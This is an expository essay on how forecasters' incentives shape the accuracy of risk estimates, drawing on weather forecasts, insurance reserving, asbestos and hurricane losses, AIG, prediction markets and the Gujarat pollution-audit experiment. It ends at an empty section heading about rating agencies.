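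Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with Rose to understand the company's procedure, offer a more technical explanation. The company's forecasters adjusted the probabilities indirectly, by changing a description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". Software then changed the numbers as little as it could to fit the new description. It counted any probability up to 29% as dry, and seems to have treated all dry forecasts as nearly equivalent. This would also produce errors at low probabilities, so the calibration figures can't distinguish between the two explanations. Both could be true, because a company that isn't harmed by a bias has little reason to fix the software that causes it.

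A larger study compared the broadcaster with the government. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, analysed nearly 13 million forecasts from 2008 to 2010, including those of a third provider. They used a skill score, which is the share by which a forecaster's Brier score improves on that of someone who always states the average frequency of rain. The results for next-day forecasts were as follows:

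| Forecaster and season | Average stated chance of rain | How often it rained | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather Service, October–March | 20.1% | 21.8% | 0.47 |
| Weather Channel, October–March | 24.8% | 21.6% | 0.42 |
| Weather Service, April–September | 18.9% | 22.0% | 0.36 |
| Weather Channel, April–September | 22.5% | 21.8% | 0.33 |

The Weather Service was more skilful in both seasons. Part of its advantage came from slightly shorter lead times in the western states, but it also did better in the Northeast, where lead times were equal. It forecast too little rain, though, and in the warm months its average forecast was further from the actual frequency of rain than The Weather Channel's. Some of that shortfall arose because the agency's website left out 0% forecasts and most 10% ones, and the researchers counted every blank as zero. The Weather Channel, meanwhile, had almost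 stopped forecasting too much rain in its next-day summer forecasts, and it forecast too little from three to seven days ahead.

The clearest sign of an incentive at work was that The Weather Channel rarely gave a 50% chance of rain, because it believed the public would take 50% as an admission of ignorance. Since it rains on only about one day in five, 50% is a strong forecast. Bickel and colleagues concluded that the policy made the forecasts worse. The company changed its numbers to suit the audience, not because it had misjudged the weather.

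Local television has the most to gain from viewers' attention. According to Next TV's *Is Your Weatherman Off the Mark?*, news brought in an estimated 35 to 40% of a typical station's revenue, and weather about 30% of that, or roughly a tenth of the total. *Accuracy of three major weather forecasting services* (Olson, 2014), summarising Silver's book on prediction, reports that local forecasters predicted too much rain far more consistently than either national service, and that some admitted doing it for ratings. When television forecasters in Kansas City gave a 100% chance of rain, it stayed dry a third of the time.

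The Kansas City figure comes from a schoolgirl, Stefanie Eggleston, and her father, who recorded the ten o'clock news on the local channels every night for seven months and noted the predictions, as The World (2013) reported. Bad Mom, Good Mom's *Frickin' Freakonomics* (2008) criticizes the study for not explaining its statistical method. On one of the study's measures of rain forecasting, the Weather Service did worse than the television stations. The Egglestons learned from the stations that no station or forecaster kept records of past predictions or compared them with the weather over the long term, according to the passages that Sandford quotes in *Why local TV weather forecasts really do suck*. Someone at one station said that presentation mattered more than accuracy when it hired meteorologists.

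Stations elsewhere did not all err in the same direction. In *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997) followed two local media outlets in Oklahoma City for 321 days and found that both predicted too little rain, especially several days ahead. When the outlets gave a 0% chance of rain, it rained about 12% of the time. Brooks, Witt and Eilts also cite an earlier study by Driscoll, which found that television forecasts of rain and temperature did not differ greatly in accuracy from the Weather Service's.

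Accuracy therefore follows incentive only loosely. The Weather Service, which had no audience to sell to, was the most skilful of the national forecasters, and the worst figures come from stations that competed for ratings. But the evidence on local stations is thin, and the Oklahoma outlets don't fit this pattern. The forecasters also differed in more than their incentives. The Weather Service scored its forecasts, while the Kansas City stations didn't record their results and so made no systematic use of the feedback available to them. A stake can affect how hard people look at their own errors as well as what they report.

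Experts may check their work more carefully when other people's money depends on it. Bayou Renaissance Man (2015) describes research by Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Daniel Weagley, which found that errors in the Weather Service's temperature readings for a city fell by about 10% when traders began buying and selling contracts on that city's temperature. The thermometers were already in place, but the contracts meant that people could lose money if a reading was wrong.

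Feedback makes accurate forecasts possible, but it does not ensure that forecasters are rewarded for reporting them honestly, whether they work for public agencies or broadcasters. In April 1997, the Weather Service predicted that the Red River would crest at 49 feet at Grand Forks, North Dakota, where the levees could hold back 52 feet. Its own record of past flood forecasts implied about a 35% chance that the river would overtop the levees. The forecasters published only the 49-foot prediction because they feared that the public would lose confidence in them if they admitted any uncertainty. The river reached 54 feet and damaged or destroyed more than three-quarters of the city's homes.

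## Insurers and actuaries, who pay for their own errors

An insurer that underestimates a flood may have to pay for the ruined houses, while a weather forecaster who makes the same mistake does not. If an insurer charges too little for a risk, it will pay out more in claims than it collects in premiums. If it charges too much, customers will buy from a competitor. Insurers therefore have a financial reason to estimate risk accurately, provided that claims arrive soon enough to reveal their errors.

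Even then, overestimating and underestimating a risk are not equally costly for insurers that compete for business. Suppose five insurers bid to cover a factory whose claims will average $100,000 a year, and their honest estimates range from $80,000 to $120,000. The factory will probably accept the lowest bid, which comes from the insurer that underestimated the risk most. Insurers need claims data both to estimate the risk and to correct for this bias.

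### From expected loss to a price

An insurer has to set its price before it knows what the product will cost. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Premium Foundations* explains that the premium has to cover claims, expenses and a profit. Actuaries, the specialists who calculate insurance prices and reserves, usually start with the expected loss, which is the frequency of claims multiplied by their average size. If 1% of workers in a class of jobs make a claim each year and the average claim is $10,000, the expected loss is $100 per worker. With enough independent policies, the actual average loss per worker will be close to that.

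The insurer then adds a loading for expenses and profit. Some expenses are fixed, while others, such as sales commissions, rise with the premium. Let L be the expected loss, F the fixed expense, and V and Q the shares of the premium that go to variable expenses and to profit. Then

Premium = (L + F) / (1 − V − Q)

With L = $100, F = $25, V = 20% and Q = 5%, the premium is $125/0.75, or about $167 per worker.

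One employer in the class may be more dangerous than the rest. Suppose an employer's record covers 500 workers for a year and shows ten claims, a rate of 2%. The workplace could be unsafe, or the employer could have been unlucky. An employer with a true rate of 1% would have ten or more claims about 3% of the time, so an insurer with 1,000 such clients would see about 30 of these bad records by chance alone. Actuaries therefore blend the client's own record with the rate for its class:

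Blended rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × class rate

Z = n/(n + k)

Z is the credibility of the client's record, and n is the amount of experience in it. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* defines k as the variance in a single client's results due to chance, divided by the variance in true rates between clients. If all employers in the class are nearly alike, k is large and the insurer relies mostly on the class rate.

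With n = 500 and k = 1,500, Z is 0.25. The blended rate is 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 1% = 1.25%, which raises the expected loss to $125 and the premium to $200. That value of k suits a class in which employers' true rates typically differ from the average by about a quarter of a percentage point. If the employer's record grew to 13,500 worker-years, Z would rise to 0.9 and its premium would be based mostly on its own claims.

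This calculation restrains an expert who might otherwise read too much into a few bad months. It works better for groups than for individuals. A textbook chapter on the Casualty Actuarial Society's syllabus (2021) calls the belief that actuaries can accurately judge individual risks one of the field's most persistent misconceptions. The calculation also requires someone to choose the right class and assumes that next year will resemble the years in the record.

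### How reserves compare with the claims

Insurers keep reserves for claims they have incurred but not yet paid. A medical malpractice claim typically takes five years to settle, and some take 20 years or more. American insurers file annual statements of what they have paid and what they still expect to pay. This lets outsiders compare early estimates with later ones, giving them a more complete record of errors than they have for most other experts on risk.

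Researchers used those statements to test a common statistical method for estimating reserves, which projects future payments from past ones and gives a range around the projection. They applied it to homeowners' insurance as it stood at the end of each year from 1989 to 2002, and compared the ranges with what the companies went on to pay. The range between the method's 10th and 90th percentiles should have contained 80% of the results, but in 1,038 comparisons it contained only about half. Payments were above the range about 20% of the time and below it about 30% of the time.

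Most companies erred in the same direction at the same time. For claims arising in 2000, 46 of 75 companies paid more than the 90th percentile, and for claims arising in 1996, 45 of 76 paid less than the 10th. Unexpected inflation or a change in the law affects every insurer at once, and a method based on past payments can't predict it. *Back-Testing the ODP Bootstrap & Mack Bootstrap Models* (2019) tested more versions of these methods, and all appeared to understate the spread of outcomes.

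Actuaries add their own judgment to such projections, but this does not always make them more accurate. American insurers across seven kinds of insurance had to raise their first estimate of the cost of claims from 2000 by 12% over the next nine years. A simple projection from past payments was right for that year, but the insurers' estimates were better in other years.

Insurers also have reasons to misstate reserves. Additions to reserves count as a cost, so a high reserve reduces taxable profit and helps a company argue for higher prices where regulators control them. *Property-Liability Insurer Reserve Error* (2012) found that insurers raise reserves for both reasons. A low reserve increases reported earnings and makes a struggling company look sounder. The paper found strong evidence that financially weak insurers under-reserve more than others, but cast doubt on the idea that they do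 so to avoid scrutiny of their solvency. Their weakness may partly result from underestimating claims, since a company that does so will also charge too little.

Evidence on motive is stronger when incentives change or differ between otherwise similar firms. American insurers reduced their loss provisions after a new accounting standard limited managers' discretion over uncertain tax positions, and the companies most exposed to the standard reduced them most. Eastman (2017), in *Three Essays on Insurer Loss Reserve Errors*, found that insurers whose financial strength rating was below their target set reserves lower to increase earnings, while those at or above their target did not. An insurer has a stake in knowing what its claims will cost and a separate stake in what it reports to tax officials, regulators and investors. Over the four decades to about 2010, inadequate reserves, whatever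 the reason for the shortfall, were the most common cause of financial impairment among American non-life insurers, accounting for about 40% of cases.

### Asbestos workers in 1918

Life insurers were wary of asbestos long before most people had heard it was dangerous. Frederick Hoffman, the statistician of the American insurer Prudential, reviewed deaths in dusty trades in a bulletin for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1918). He wrote that American and Canadian life insurers "generally declined" asbestos workers because of the "assumed health-injurious conditions of the industry".

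The word "assumed" was accurate, because Prudential had records of only 13 deaths among asbestos workers from 1907 to 1914. Three were from tuberculosis, and Hoffman considered 13 deaths too few for a definite conclusion. For some other trades, the company had enough records to measure the danger. It knew of 384 deaths among engravers from 1897 to 1914, of which 33% were from tuberculosis of the lungs, compared with about 14% of deaths among men generally. The excess appeared in every age group up to 54.

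Under the credibility formula, a record that small would have had almost no weight, and an actuary would have relied on the rate for a wider class. If that class was workers who breathed mineral dust, the rate was high. Lung disease among stonecutters, for example, had been known for two centuries. The insurers probably reasoned similarly, with or without a formula.

Hoffman also cited a British factory inspector's report of five deaths from phthisis, or wasting lung disease, in five years among fewer than 40 workers at a factory that wove asbestos. That is at least 25 deaths per 1,000 workers a year, compared with about 2 to 3 per 1,000 from pulmonary tuberculosis among English working men aged 25 to 54 at the time. The comparison is rough, and the factory may have been unusually bad, since the inspector investigated it after receiving information from the registrar-general. Hoffman called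 for a fuller medical investigation.

The insurers were right that the work was dangerous, but the episode is weak evidence that they could judge how dangerous it was. Hoffman suspected that the dust made workers vulnerable to tuberculosis, whereas many of the later lawsuits concerned mesothelioma, a lethal cancer. Life insurers also had little to lose by being cautious. The American asbestos industry was small, so refusing its workers meant giving up few premiums, while accepting them could mean paying for early deaths. Asbestos manufacturers, whose own studies later found evidence of harm, had much more to lose by acting on it.

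Refusing these workers also limited what insurers could learn. A company that doesn't insure people in a trade has no claims from which to calculate their death rate, so its suspicion can go untested for decades.

### Claims that arrive decades later

Other insurers had sold liability policies to companies that made or used asbestos, promising to pay if people sued over injuries. Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, so the experts who priced those policies had no early claims to learn from. Life insurers only had to judge whether asbestos work shortened lives, while liability insurers also had to predict how many people would sue and what courts would award them long afterwards.

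The estimates kept rising even after the danger was common knowledge. In 2012, the rating agency AM Best raised its estimate of insurers' ultimate asbestos losses by $10 billion, according to Claims Journal (2012). Insurers were then adding about $2 billion in losses a year, and awards had grown as lawyers concentrated on the sickest patients. AM Best later raised its estimate by another 18%, to $100 billion, according to Pinsent Masons' *US insurers' expected asbestos liability to increase, says agency*. AM Best's *Asbestos & Environmental Reserves Continue on a Steady Decline*, which covers data up to the end of 2024, keeps that figure. But in 2024, more than a century after Hoffman's bulletin, insurers' newly recognised asbestos losses rose by 37%, to $1.5 billion.

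Slow claims also led US insurers to misprice long-term care insurance, which covers nursing homes and help at home. Customers often buy it in middle age and claim 20 or more years later. Insurers that sold these policies in the 1980s and 1990s expected far more customers to cancel than actually did. Customers who stop paying usually lose their cover, which spares the insurer a possible claim.

A small error in the cancellation rate compounds over time. Suppose a company expects 5% of customers to cancel each year, but only 1% do. Ignoring deaths, 82% will still hold their policies after 20 years, instead of the 36% the company planned for. It then has more than twice as many potential claimants as it allowed for when setting the price. Interest rates also fell, so insurers earned less than expected on the premiums they had collected. The company could detect the low cancellation rate within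 a few years, but by then it had sold many policies at the old price.

### Correlated losses and Hurricane Andrew

Property insurers usually learn quickly what a storm has cost them, but severe storms are rare and damage thousands of houses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each with a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 loss. If separate house fires cause the losses, the insurer will nearly always have between 70 and 130 claims a year, at a cost of about $10 million. If one hurricane would destroy all the houses, the expected cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer will typically pay nothing for decades and then owe $1 billion.

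There is an 82% chance that 20 years will pass without that hurricane. During that time, a competitor that leaves hurricanes out of its prices can charge less, win customers and report good profits, so competition rewards underestimating the risk until the hurricane comes.

American insurers once marked the properties they covered with pins on a map, so that one disaster would not hit too many of them. Churney and Ma (2012), of the catastrophe-modelling company AIR Worldwide, report that the practice had largely died out by the 1960s and 1970s, because it was slow and there had been no major losses. Many companies estimated hurricane losses from their own limited claims history. Population density on the southeast Atlantic coast rose by 75% between 1970 and 1990, so the older claims dated from when there was much less on the coast to destroy. Karen Clark, AIR's founder, told Business Insurance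 that insurers had stopped tracking how much property they covered in different areas, which is data they could have collected themselves.

Hurricane Hugo struck near Charleston, South Carolina, in 1989 and cost insurers about $4 billion. According to Insurance & Technology, the size of the loss falsely reassured them, and people in the industry came to treat $7 billion as the most a hurricane could cost. Clark's first hurricane model had produced losses of up to $60 billion, but even companies that used such models did not really believe the numbers.

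Hurricane Andrew hit southern Florida in August 1992. Within hours, AIR estimated insured losses of up to $13 billion, a figure most of the industry doubted. The final figure was $15.5 billion. Churney and Ma count 11 insurers that became insolvent, while AXA XL's *Remembering Hurricane Andrew's lessons, 30 years later* cites a count of at least 16.

That November, Clark argued in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (1992) that the damage should have surprised no insurer. Andrew's winds were about as strong as Hugo's, but the Miami area had nearly four times as many people as Charleston. Multiplying Hugo's $4 billion loss by four gives $16 billion, close to Andrew's actual loss. That calculation is easy in hindsight, and it ignores differences in buildings and in the storms' paths. But AIR had built its model five years before Andrew, so its warning did not depend on hindsight. AIR sold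 hurricane models and so had a stake in making insurers worry about hurricanes, yet it judged the risk more accurately than the insurers who would pay the claims.

Insurers widely adopted such models after Andrew. Churney and Ma report that only three very small Florida companies became insolvent after the record hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005. Better models may have helped, but insurers had also raised prices and deductibles, and Florida had set up a state fund to share the largest losses. In Verisk's *Global insured catastrophe losses now expected to average $171 billion annually* (2026), the head of the company's modelling business warned that a quiet hurricane season can still lead insurers to cut prices and keep more risk. Verisk's estimate of average annual losses had risen by $19 billion, even though no hurricane had made landfall in the United States the year before.

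### AIG and pay that came before the loss

A company's stake in accuracy does not guarantee that its employees share it. The financial products division of the American insurer AIG, run by Joseph Cassano, sold credit default swaps. The Los Angeles Times' *Former AIG exec defends his actions* describes these contracts as derivatives that act like insurance on bonds. AIG received regular fees and agreed to cover losses on securities backed by bundles of loans, including subprime mortgages.

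The swaps looked safe because they covered only the top layer of each security, which would lose money only after the layers below it had been wiped out. In August 2007, Cassano told investors that it was hard to imagine a realistic scenario in which AIG would lose "one dollar" on them, a remark the Lowy Institute later quoted as typical of the period's hubris. AIG had no claims record to test that judgment against, because the securities were too new to have been through a nationwide fall in house prices. Such a fall would also damage many of the underlying loans at once, however widely AIG had spread them.

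AIG blamed its loss for the last quarter of 2007 on an $11 billion write-down of the swaps, according to the Associated Press (2010). The contracts also required AIG to hand over collateral to its customers before anyone knew the final losses. Credit Writedowns' *AIG's Cassano* (2010) identifies AIG's inability to meet these demands as a major trigger of its collapse. Cassano still maintained in 2010 that the swaps would have produced few, if any, realised losses if the bailout had not ended them early. Even if he was right, he had misjudged the more immediate risk that AIG would run out of cash.

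The swaps brought in fees each year but would produce losses only in a severe downturn, so a manager who earned a share of annual profits could grow rich before anyone learned whether the price had been too low. The wiki SourceWatch's *Joe Cassano* puts his earnings before he left in March 2008 at $315 million, including $280 million in cash. This pay gave him a strong incentive to sell swaps, but it does not show that he knew they were dangerous. According to Insurance Journal's *Financial Crisis Panel Hears from AIG’s Cassano, Goldman’s Lewis* (2010), he testified that he had meant what he told investors and had not expected any real economic losses. Mortgage managers bought expensive houses before the crash, which suggests that they did not expect it and is a reason to take his claim seriously. But he made that claim after the crash, in his own defense.

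AIG's shareholders and the public bore much of the cost. By the time Cassano testified in June 2010, the federal government had spent $132 billion on the rescue and owned 80% of the company, and congressional analysts expected taxpayers to lose $36 billion.

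## Betting and prediction markets

Traders in a prediction market put up their own money first and get paid only if they are right, whereas AIG's managers collected their pay long before anyone knew what the swaps would cost. The traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens, such as a candidate winning an election, and nothing if it does not.

### How a price becomes a probability

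Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins costs 60 cents. A trader who gives the candidate a 70% chance expects to gain 10 cents by buying it. A trader who gives the candidate a 50% chance expects to gain the same amount by paying 40 cents for the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the candidate loses. Bets on the candidate raise the price and bets against lower it, until nobody wants to stake more at the current price. People then read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance of winning.

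Prediction markets can produce accurate estimates even if no trader is impartial. If a campaign worker buys a contract on their candidate at 75 cents out of loyalty, anyone with a more realistic view can expect to profit by selling it to them, including someone who supports the same candidate. A toxicologist whose employer wants reassurance gains from a low estimate whether or not it is true, but a trader gains only if the outcome matches the bet. Traders who hold a contract have a reason to talk up its chances, but those on the other side have an equal reason to talk them down.

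The economist Charles Manski showed in 2006 that a prediction market's price isn't necessarily the average of what traders believe. Suppose 100 traders have $1 each and stake all of it. Sixty of them think an event has a 65% chance and 40 think it has a 10% chance, so their average belief is 43%. At a price of 60 cents, the first group's $60 buys 100 contracts on the event, and the second group's $40 buys 100 contracts against it at 40 cents each. The market balances at 60%, well above the average belief. Judging whether prices are accurate therefore requires comparing them with outcomes.

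### How accurate the prices are

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes using 353 million trades on two large exchanges: Kalshi, which is federally regulated in the US, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain and lets people trade under pseudonyms. Sports prices were close to calibrated in the two days before a contract closed, but political prices were too close to 50%. On Kalshi, a price of 75 cents corresponded to a chance of about 89% in politics but 69% in weather. Prices more than a month before closing were generally less reliable than those in the final hour, again because they were too close to 50%.

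In Kalshi's political markets, prices in trades of more than 100 contracts were further from the true frequencies than prices in single-contract trades, although the evidence for the same pattern on Polymarket is weak. Le also estimates that roughly half of the variation in calibration across categories, time spans and trade sizes is noise.

Few forecasters can improve on a market price. ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, takes half its questions from forecasting platforms. For each of these, it shows entrants the platform's price or crowd forecast from ten days before their answers are due. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that an AI system from the company Cassi had ranked above the superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, on these questions. Dominus (2026),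 in *The Copier Line*, then compared 527 entrants with the market price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, a few of the 527 would appear to beat the market by luck.

Without that correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast both beat the price. Others had singled out both before the analysis, which is a reason to test them separately, and they may have a real edge. But the superforecasters' result rests on only 57 questions, which they answered once, in July 2024.

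The comparison put the entrants at some disadvantage, because it used the price on the day their answers were due, ten days newer than the one they were shown. Even so, three-quarters of the entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying the older price. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without a price, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. With the price they scored 68.1, but copying it would have scored 70.9. Some of the platforms, such as Metaculus and Manifold, do not rely on real-money bets, so these results are better evidence for pooling many people's forecasts than for making them risk money.

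Researchers have also used markets to test experts' judgment of their own field. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) had psychologists trade on whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. The final price was on the correct side of 50% for 29 of 41 studies, or 71%, while a survey of the traders beforehand was right for 58%. The traders were too optimistic overall. The average price implied that about 55% of the findings would replicate, but only 39% did.

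Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated the exercise with 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. The market implied that 63% would replicate, and 13 of them (62%) did. The average answer in a survey was 61%, which means much of the accuracy came from what the researchers already knew rather than from the betting.

### Long shots and thin trading

Bettors tend to overpay for unlikely outcomes. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found that low-priced contracts on Kalshi won far less often than buyers needed to break even after fees, while high-priced ones earned a small profit. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) tested for the same bias in 588 million Polymarket trades. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.35% of the money staked, and purchases at 90 cents or more gained 0.83%.

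The estimated loss on long shots is uncertain, with a 95% interval running from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. Polymarket groups related contracts into events, such as one contract for each candidate in an election, and the estimate also depends on how those events are weighted. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe weighted events equally, long shots gained 4.09%. The loss came mainly from the events that attracted the most long-shot money. Political long shots lost 46%, while those in sports showed no clear loss.

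These long shots had an average price of about 1.2 cents and about 1% of them paid out, so the 19% loss reflects an error of only about 0.2 percentage points in probability. Traders have little incentive to correct such a small error. If an event with a 2% chance trades at 3 cents, a trader who bets against it must put up 97 cents to gain an average of 1 cent. Fees can use up that gain, and Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* shows that they can create a form of long-shot bias by themselves. But long shots also lost money in Polymarket's markets without reported fees, so fees are not the whole explanation.

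For rare dangers, even a small pricing error can be much larger than the true probability. Kalshi's contracts also can't trade below 1 cent, a price that implies a 1% chance, so a market there on the loss of a space shuttle could have shown the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 but not the managers' far lower one.

Many markets have little trading. The median Kalshi market in Le's data had only 47 trades, so its price may reflect the views of a few people. Calibration studies that count every trade, as Le's does, mostly measure busy markets and are a poor guide to quiet ones.

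### Manipulation and insiders

Someone with a large interest outside the market may be willing to lose money on bets that move the price. A company that wants to reassure its investors could bet heavily against an accident at its own plant, pushing the price from 10 cents to 4. Other traders can profit by buying at 4 cents, but only if they notice and have enough money to outbid the company. In a laboratory experiment in 2006, Hanson, Oprea and Porter rewarded some traders for raising the price. The other traders adjusted their offers to compensate, and prices were no less accurate than before. But those traders knew that manipulators might be present, and in a real market with 47 trades, there may be nobody watching for them.

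A manipulator can also trade with accomplices to make a market look busier than it is. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe left out purchases by accounts that dealt mostly with a few partners, a possible sign of such trading. These accounts were 17.7% of all accounts but made 3.9% of purchases by value.

Insiders can make a prediction market's price more accurate. If a contract on a product launch costs 30 cents and an employee knows the launch is tomorrow, the employee's purchases push the price towards $1 and reveal something the company has kept secret. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, prediction markets have courted insiders for their information. But employees who trade on confidential plans usually breach a duty to their employer, and they profit at the expense of traders who could not have known about those plans.

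At least one AI company has fired an employee over insider trading on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting Wired, reports that OpenAI told staff in early 2026 that the employee had used confidential company information in connection with prediction markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI did not disclose the trades. Separately, the data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions on OpenAI-related events as suspicious. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. The timing is suggestive, but nobody has publicly tied these accounts to OpenAI staff.

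In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with fraud and money laundering over bets on Polymarket. They allege that he used confidential company data to make about $1.2 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). One bet was on who would be Google's most-searched person of 2025, so the case concerns search data, not plans for AI. In September, he asked the court to dismiss the charges. His lawyers argue that the bets were gambling not covered by the US law on financial contracts (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

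*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) examines 41.6 million Kalshi trades for the effects of informed trading. Informed trades moved prices more in "single-name" markets than in broad ones. Market makers, who stand ready to trade with anyone, should lose money to insiders. They still did well because other traders bet too often that events would happen, and those traders' losses in effect covered what the insiders took.

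In principle, an engineer who knew of a hidden danger could use a market to warn the public without going to a newspaper. But the known and suspected cases of insider betting at AI companies involve bets on launch dates and executives' jobs, which resolve within days or months. A market on accidents would also give an employee who had bet that one would happen a reason to let it happen.

### Why distant risks have no useful price

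Money in a long-running bet could be earning interest elsewhere. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 20 years if an event happens, and everyone agrees that the event is 90% likely. At 4% interest, the contract is worth

0.90 × $1 / 1.04²⁰ ≈ $0.41

today, if the stake earns nothing in the meantime. Someone who read that price as a probability would think the event more likely not to happen.

The market would probably not produce even that price. The exchange needs $1 of stakes to back each pair of opposite contracts, and a trader who was certain of winning would pay no more than $0.46 for $1 in 20 years. Two traders who were each certain that the other was wrong would together put up only about $0.91, so they wouldn't bet. For shorter periods, two traders will bet if their probabilities are far enough apart. If one thinks the chance is a and the other thinks it is b, the bet is worthwhile to both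 only if

a − b ≥ 1.04ᵀ − 1

where T is the number of years until the contract pays.

| Years until payment | Value today of a contract on a 90% event | Smallest gap between two traders' probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.87 | 4 points |
| 5 | $0.74 | 22 points |
| 10 | $0.61 | 48 points |
| 20 | $0.41 | No gap is large enough |

People who enjoy betting may trade anyway, but then the price reflects their tastes as well as their beliefs.

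The exchange could invest the stakes and pass on the return. If it paid 4% a year, the 20-year contract would again be worth 90 cents. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in 2024. Interest would not attract traders who hope to earn more from shares, and every trader would have to trust the exchange to survive for 20 years. Paying interest also would not make feedback any faster.

Interest payments can't make a bet on human extinction worthwhile, because nobody would be alive to collect. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worth nothing to a buyer who cares only about the money, even one who thinks extinction is almost certain. Its price could therefore be near zero whatever traders believed about the risk.

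One way around this is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. The bet works like a 13-year loan at about 5.5% interest above inflation, which the borrower repays only if the world survives. Someone who could otherwise borrow at 2% above inflation would lose on these terms unless the chance of doom was at least 35%, but someone who would otherwise pay 5.5% could accept them without expecting doom. It is therefore hard to infer anyone's estimate of the chance of doom from the terms without knowing what borrowing would otherwise cost them. The lender also has to trust that a person who expects the world to end will save enough to repay.

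*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes another method, which scores forecasts without needing an outcome. It rewards forecasters for predicting the median forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters. On questions with known answers, this worked about as well as scoring people against the outcome, and organisers can pay the winners at once, even for questions about extinction. But the method rewards agreement, so a forecaster who believes a catastrophe has a 10% chance, and expects the other group to say 2%, earns the most by answering 2%. If both groups share a bias, because they have read the same reports or work in the same industry, the scores will not reveal it.

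## When independent checks make interested experts accurate

When an outcome is too distant to bet on, someone else can still assess the risk independently. But many checkers are less independent than they appear. Companies usually choose and pay the accountants who audit their books, and firms that issue bonds often pay the agencies that rate those bonds. A client who dislikes one report can hire a competitor next time, so the checker also has a stake in the conclusion.

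### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when that stake is removed comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the regulator. A bad report could be expensive for the plant. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants.

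The old system had rules against cheating. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about $800. The low price suggests that auditors often skipped some of the samples.

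Of the 473 plants in the experiment, the researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the chance of a recheck, and someone who falsified readings on ten visits, each with a 20% chance of a recheck, would have an 89% chance of facing at least one. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors received about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter received $700.

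Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. For airborne particles, these auditors had reported 93% of plants within the legal limit, and 73% in a narrow band just below it. In the rechecks, 59% of plants were over the limit and only 19% were in that band. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which suggests that auditors were writing down a safe-looking number without measuring. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 84% of readings as compliant, compared with 56% in the rechecks. The researchers treat the difference, 29% of readings, as false reports of compliance.

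The new system made such false reports about 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported 18 percentage points fewer compliant readings at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the result. These firms could measure pollution honestly, and did so more often when honest reports no longer lost them business. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the new system's particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

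The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants in the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most severely, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Part of the difference comes from a few old-system plants with very high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11, but Duflo and colleagues think the high readings were genuine because those plants had a record of violations.

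The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed, though there are some clues. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors under the old system also reported more accurately after a surprise recheck of one of their clients. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, because auditors paid higher fees could still take bribes if nothing else changed, and plants could still look for a lenient auditor if rechecks were the only change.

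Adding inspections had less effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives preliminary results from a second experiment, in which retired staff of the regulator helped raise official inspections from two to four a year. Plants received more citations for violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separate an inspection from a penalty.

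### Two teams inside a rating agency

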